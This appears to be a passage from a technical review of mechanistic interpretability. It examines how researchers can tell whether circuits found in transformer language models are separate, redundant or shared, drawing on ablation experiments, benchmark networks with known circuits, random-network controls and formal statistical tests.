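The similar results across word frequencies would mean little if the tests could never detect a real difference. To check that they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

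Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLPs after the first layer did the reverse. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different components for the two rules.

ACDC and the transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 14% by chance. A circuit from one run worked almost perfectly on new prompts for the same rule, but the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

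The control shows that the method can distinguish two mechanisms that do different things on different inputs. The control doesn't test parallel circuits, which run on the same input and may do the same thing. In the network with two copies of one signal, for example, a search might select copy A for one set of prompts and copy B for another. Each circuit would then transfer perfectly to the other's prompts even though the network contains two routes, so good transfer rules out specialised circuits but not redundant ones.

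### Many mechanisms or many views of one

Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits coexist in the model and that each, unlike backup heads, supports the task during normal operation. Bayat Makou and colleagues believe that a search returns one of many subgraphs that carry out the same computation, so differences between subgraphs aren't evidence of different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues believe that different sentence templates do activate different circuits. They infer that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task that can be phrased in countless ways.

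The results for the IOI circuits count against the first view in its simplest form. Removing circuit A takes away only 96 of B's 1,289 edges, so if B were an independent mechanism, the model should still be able to do the task. Instead, accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the level of guessing. Removing B has the same effect, although A keeps 1,062 of its 1,158 edges.

One possible explanation is that the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, in which case A and B aren't separate. Another is that B works only when the rest of the model is switched off, because other components normally outweigh its output or change its inputs. B would then be sufficient in the pruned model, but the intact model wouldn't rely on it. This second explanation probably applies to the three-edge circuit.

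Bayat Makou and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. Removing any one of their 75 circuits lowered accuracy to at most 0.44%, and to zero for 69 of them. The model therefore had no complete spare circuit, but each circuit probably included much of the shared core, so the result doesn't rule out redundancy outside that core.

Their evidence also doesn't establish that there is only one mechanism. They list three possible reasons for the variety: an unstable search, several minimal subgraphs for one computation, and real redundancy in the model. They acknowledge that the results they link to redundancy would fit the second reason equally well. Even the shared core could contain two redundant routes, since a majority count would include both if most searches kept both.

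Different templates may require different computations, as the two rules in the control did. But low overlap between their circuits isn't enough to show this, because the word-frequency circuits also differed and still worked on each other's inputs. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would be a better test.

For the IOI circuits, the most useful experiment would keep the 96 shared edges and test the model three times: without the 1,062 edges found only in A, without the 1,193 found only in B, and without both sets. If the model could still do the task after losing either set alone, but not after losing both, A and B would be real alternatives. If removing either set alone made the model fail, it would need edges from both, and neither circuit would fully explain how the intact model does the task.

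## What evidence would show that two circuits are separate

Nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 small, so researchers can't check whether a test on that model gives the right answer. They can check their tests on networks they have built to contain particular circuits. They can also run their methods on networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanisms to find.

### Networks with known circuits

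Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The designer knows exactly which heads and MLP layers carry out each step, but the resulting networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained more realistic networks to run known programs. Their collection contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 run Tracr programs and one runs a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training method assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer and then imposes three requirements:

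1. The transformer gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. When the researchers copy the value of one step from a second input into both the program and the transformer, the two outputs match.
3. When they copy the activation of a component that has no assigned step, the answer stays the same.

Suppose the program adds a and b, then adds c. The first input is 2, 3 and 4, and the second is 6, 1 and 5. Copying a + b from the second input into the first gives 7 + 4 = 11. The transformer must also output 11 when the activation of its component for a + b is copied over in the same way. If that component held only a, the transformer would output 6 + 3 + 4 = 13.

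Components outside the intended circuit still affected the output without the third requirement. Resampling or mean-ablating those components had little effect once the requirement was added, but zero-ablating them sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The third requirement only stops an outside component from changing the output as the input varies, so it can still supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on.

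They then tested five ways of searching for circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no clear difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains an on-off mask over the components, although earlier comparisons on hand-traced circuits had not found a clear difference between those two methods. Plain EAP did badly, perhaps partly because it depends on gradients and the training had left these very small. The ranking might therefore differ on ordinary models.

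These networks also leave out most of what makes circuits hard to separate. Each one runs a single algorithm and has few features, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders. The second requirement also discourages redundancy, because a duplicate route would preserve the old answer when the assigned component changes. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a language model, but success shows only that it can find one clean circuit.

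### Several circuits through one MLP

A follow-up project trained several known circuits into the same transformer. It used four tasks, including checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. The designers first trained each task into its own transformer to check that the planned circuit would work, then combined tasks in one network. The first token of each input indicates the task. The circuits share the same MLP layers but use different attention heads.

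The loss combines the three requirements:

L = 0.4 L_answer + L_assigned + 0.4 L_unassigned

The follow-up also closes a possible loophole in the third requirement. Gupta and colleagues had changed one unassigned component at a time. Two spare heads could in principle duplicate a step while a later layer discarded whichever output differed from the rest, so no single change would reveal them. The follow-up changes each unassigned component with a probability of 50%, so two spare heads both change on a quarter of the training steps.

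The project released its trained networks, but nobody on it tested whether their neurons were polysemantic. The training doesn't guarantee that they are, because it assigns steps to a whole MLP layer, and two tasks could use different neurons in the same layer. The designers expected superposition to require more tasks or a narrower network. They also pointed out that if a sparse autoencoder failed to find the expected features, it would be hard to tell whether the autoencoder or the training had gone wrong.

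Even if the neurons are polysemantic, only one task determines the output on each input. The benchmark can therefore test whether a method identifies which circuits use a component, but not whether it finds every circuit behind a behaviour. Testing that would require training a model to produce the same answer through two assigned circuits, which neither project did.

### Random networks as a control

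In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported activity in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and argues that interpretability methods need a similar check. Researchers should run the whole method on random networks with the same architecture. If it finds equally good explanations there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The p-value is

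p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and n is the number that score at least as high as the trained one. If a circuit search scores 0.9 on the trained network and reaches 0.9 on 3 of 100 random networks, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, were better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

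A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the later weights. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have credited them with information already in the embeddings.

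The choice of random network determines what the control tests. Reinitialising one block tests whether the explanation depends on what that block learned, while using a partly trained network shows how much of the result appears early in training. But none of these controls can distinguish one circuit from two. In the network with two copies of one signal, a circuit containing only A could outperform every random network while leaving out B.

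To show that two circuits are separate, researchers need a control in which there is nothing to separate. Hamblin and colleagues used random halves of images, and the same approach works with the formula above. Suppose the circuits for naming the indirect object and for closing quotation marks overlap by 30%, while each of 100 random divisions of the combined prompts gives two circuits that overlap by more than 30%. Then p is 1/101, or about 0.01, so dividing the data is unlikely to explain the low overlap by itself. The low overlap could still reflect superficial differences between the prompts, as it apparently did for rare and common words.

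### How published circuits fare in formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
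- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges.

They applied these tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
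| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and documentation circuits come from very small transformers, while the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, does not make either circuit noticeably less faithful.

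The published circuits are still far from random. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equal number of random edges from outside it.

Passing one of the three tests is weaker evidence than failing it. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit meets the standard, so a circuit can also pass because there is too little data to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

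The amount of damage can also mislead. For IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the activations of the entire model, though this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that removing a circuit and measuring the damage isn't enough to judge its quality.

The tests also give inconsistent results for redundant routes. In the network where A and B carry copies of one signal, a circuit with only A fails the independence test because B still carries the answer after A is removed. This correctly shows that a route is missing. But the circuit with both A and B fails the minimality test because removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who insisted on minimality would reject the correct description.

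*MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, uses similar checks. The model should fail without the circuit, and a random subgraph of the same size should not be able to replace it. The circuit should also contain the components that people had previously identified, which the paper treats as evidence that the circuit captures the real mechanism. This evidence is weak when the published circuits fail formal tests.

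### Every subset of 12 neurons

Comparing a circuit with random components is a common control, but a group of neurons can pass it without carrying any information about the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example. It was prompted by a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. To find out how many neurons such a group needs, Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

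The first study used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a circuit for recalling capitals.

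But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant, typically about 2.5, and typically differed by only 0.12 between questions. Zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relied on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular country. The random-neuron control could not reveal this because random neurons don't supply that constant.

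The second study used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was "Simba", and counted the answer as flipped when the model came to prefer "Simba" to "Scar":

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
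|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the selected 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The effect of these neurons depends on the question. It was much smaller on other questions, even with activations from the matching first step. However, activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

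The last row of the table does not establish that the circuits are redundant, even though two separate sets of neurons can each change the answer, because a single mechanism spread over all 12 neurons could give the same result. Suppose each neuron lowers the lead of "Scar" by 0.6 and these effects add up. If the lead is 3, any six neurons will flip the answer, so the 12 divide into two sets that each work. If the lead is 5, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, so any two sets that work must overlap.

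The data fit this explanation fairly well. The neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects, though somewhat smaller. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be confirmed on new questions.

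The study is small, with one random group per question, and it changed activations only at the last token. It selected most neurons for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz did not generate text to check whether the non-overlapping subsets produce the new answer. The capital-city result is the most useful part because it shows how to improve the control, by replacing a group's activations with values from similar inputs as well as comparing the group with random neurons.

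### Removing two circuits separately and together

To test whether two circuits are separate, a researcher needs at least two behaviours and three removals. Suppose circuit A appears to name the indirect object and circuit B appears to close quotation marks. On each task, the right answer starts with a logit difference of 3. All the numbers in this part are invented:

| Removed | Fall on names | Fall on quotation marks |
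|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| A and B | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Random components, same number as A | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Removing A mainly harms naming, and removing B mainly harms closing quotation marks. Both tests are necessary, because the result of removing A alone could just mean that naming is more fragile than closing quotation marks. The third row shows that the effects are additive, so neither circuit was compensating for the loss of the other.

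Other arrangements produce different patterns. In each cell below, the first number is the fall on names and the second is the fall on quotation marks:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 2.4, 0 | 0, 2.1 | 2.4, 2.1 |
| One shared circuit | 2.4, 2.1 | 2.4, 2.1 | 2.4, 2.1 |
| Redundant circuits for names | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.4, 0 |
| A names, with B as a backup | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.4, 0 |

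If the circuits are shared, A and B might be two labels for the same parts or two stages of one computation. Either way, once one is removed, removing the other does no further damage.

To tell a redundant circuit from a backup, the researcher also has to measure what B contributes with and without A. If B adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" in both cases, it was always active. If it adds 0.1 while A is working and 1.7 after A is removed, it is mostly a backup. The sign of each fall also matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, keeps the sign of its faithfulness scores because a negative score can indicate that a circuit reverses the behaviour.

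Many circuits will overlap without being identical. Suppose circuit A handles names, circuit B handles quotation marks, and both use an attention head that detects names and quotation marks. Removing all of A also removes that head, so it harms both behaviours and the circuits look like one. The researcher should therefore separately remove the parts found only in A, the parts found only in B, and the shared parts. If the first removal harms only naming, the second harms only quotation marks, and the third harms both, the circuits are distinct but share a component. If that component is polysemantic, the researcher also has to split it into its different functions before claiming that the circuits are fully separate.

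When parallel circuits each supply part of one answer, researchers need to measure those parts separately. Removing either the size path or the last-digit path from an addition circuit makes the final answer wrong, so checking only whether the answer is correct doesn't distinguish the two paths. A researcher could instead measure whether the answer is about the right size and whether its last digit is correct. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku gave evidence of this kind.

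### An order for the tests

No single experiment rules out every mistake. The tests below are ordered so that each is easier to interpret if the circuits have passed the earlier ones.

1. **Use networks with known circuits.** Include circuits that overlap and circuits that duplicate each other. This rules out a method that can't separate circuits even when the right answer is available.
2. **Use controls with nothing to find.** Run the method on random networks and on random halves of the same data. This rules out structure that the method would report anywhere.
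3. **Repeat the search.** Change the random starting point and swap in equivalent prompts, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that such swaps can change a circuit substantially. This rules out mistaking an unstable search for two mechanisms.
4. **Run each circuit on the other's inputs.** Keep only the edges that the search selected. This rules out two subgraphs that carry out the same computation.
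5. **Replace activations with values from similar inputs.** Compare the result with the same replacement in random components. This rules out a constant signal, like the one in the capital-city neurons, and general damage to the model.
6. **Remove the parts unique to each circuit.** Use the original model, measure both behaviours and test the shared parts separately. This rules out counting one shared circuit as two.
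7. **Remove both circuits together.** Then look for other components that have become important, as co-ablation does. This rules out dismissing a redundant or backup circuit as useless.
8. **Vary the rest of the model adversarially.** Keep one circuit and let an optimiser choose what else remains. This rules out a circuit that works only when the components that would oppose it are missing.
9. **Predict new results in advance.** Choose the prompts, interventions and measures before looking at the outcome. This rules out a success that comes from trying many candidates and reporting the best. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a statistical method for researchers who have to keep refining their candidates as results come in.
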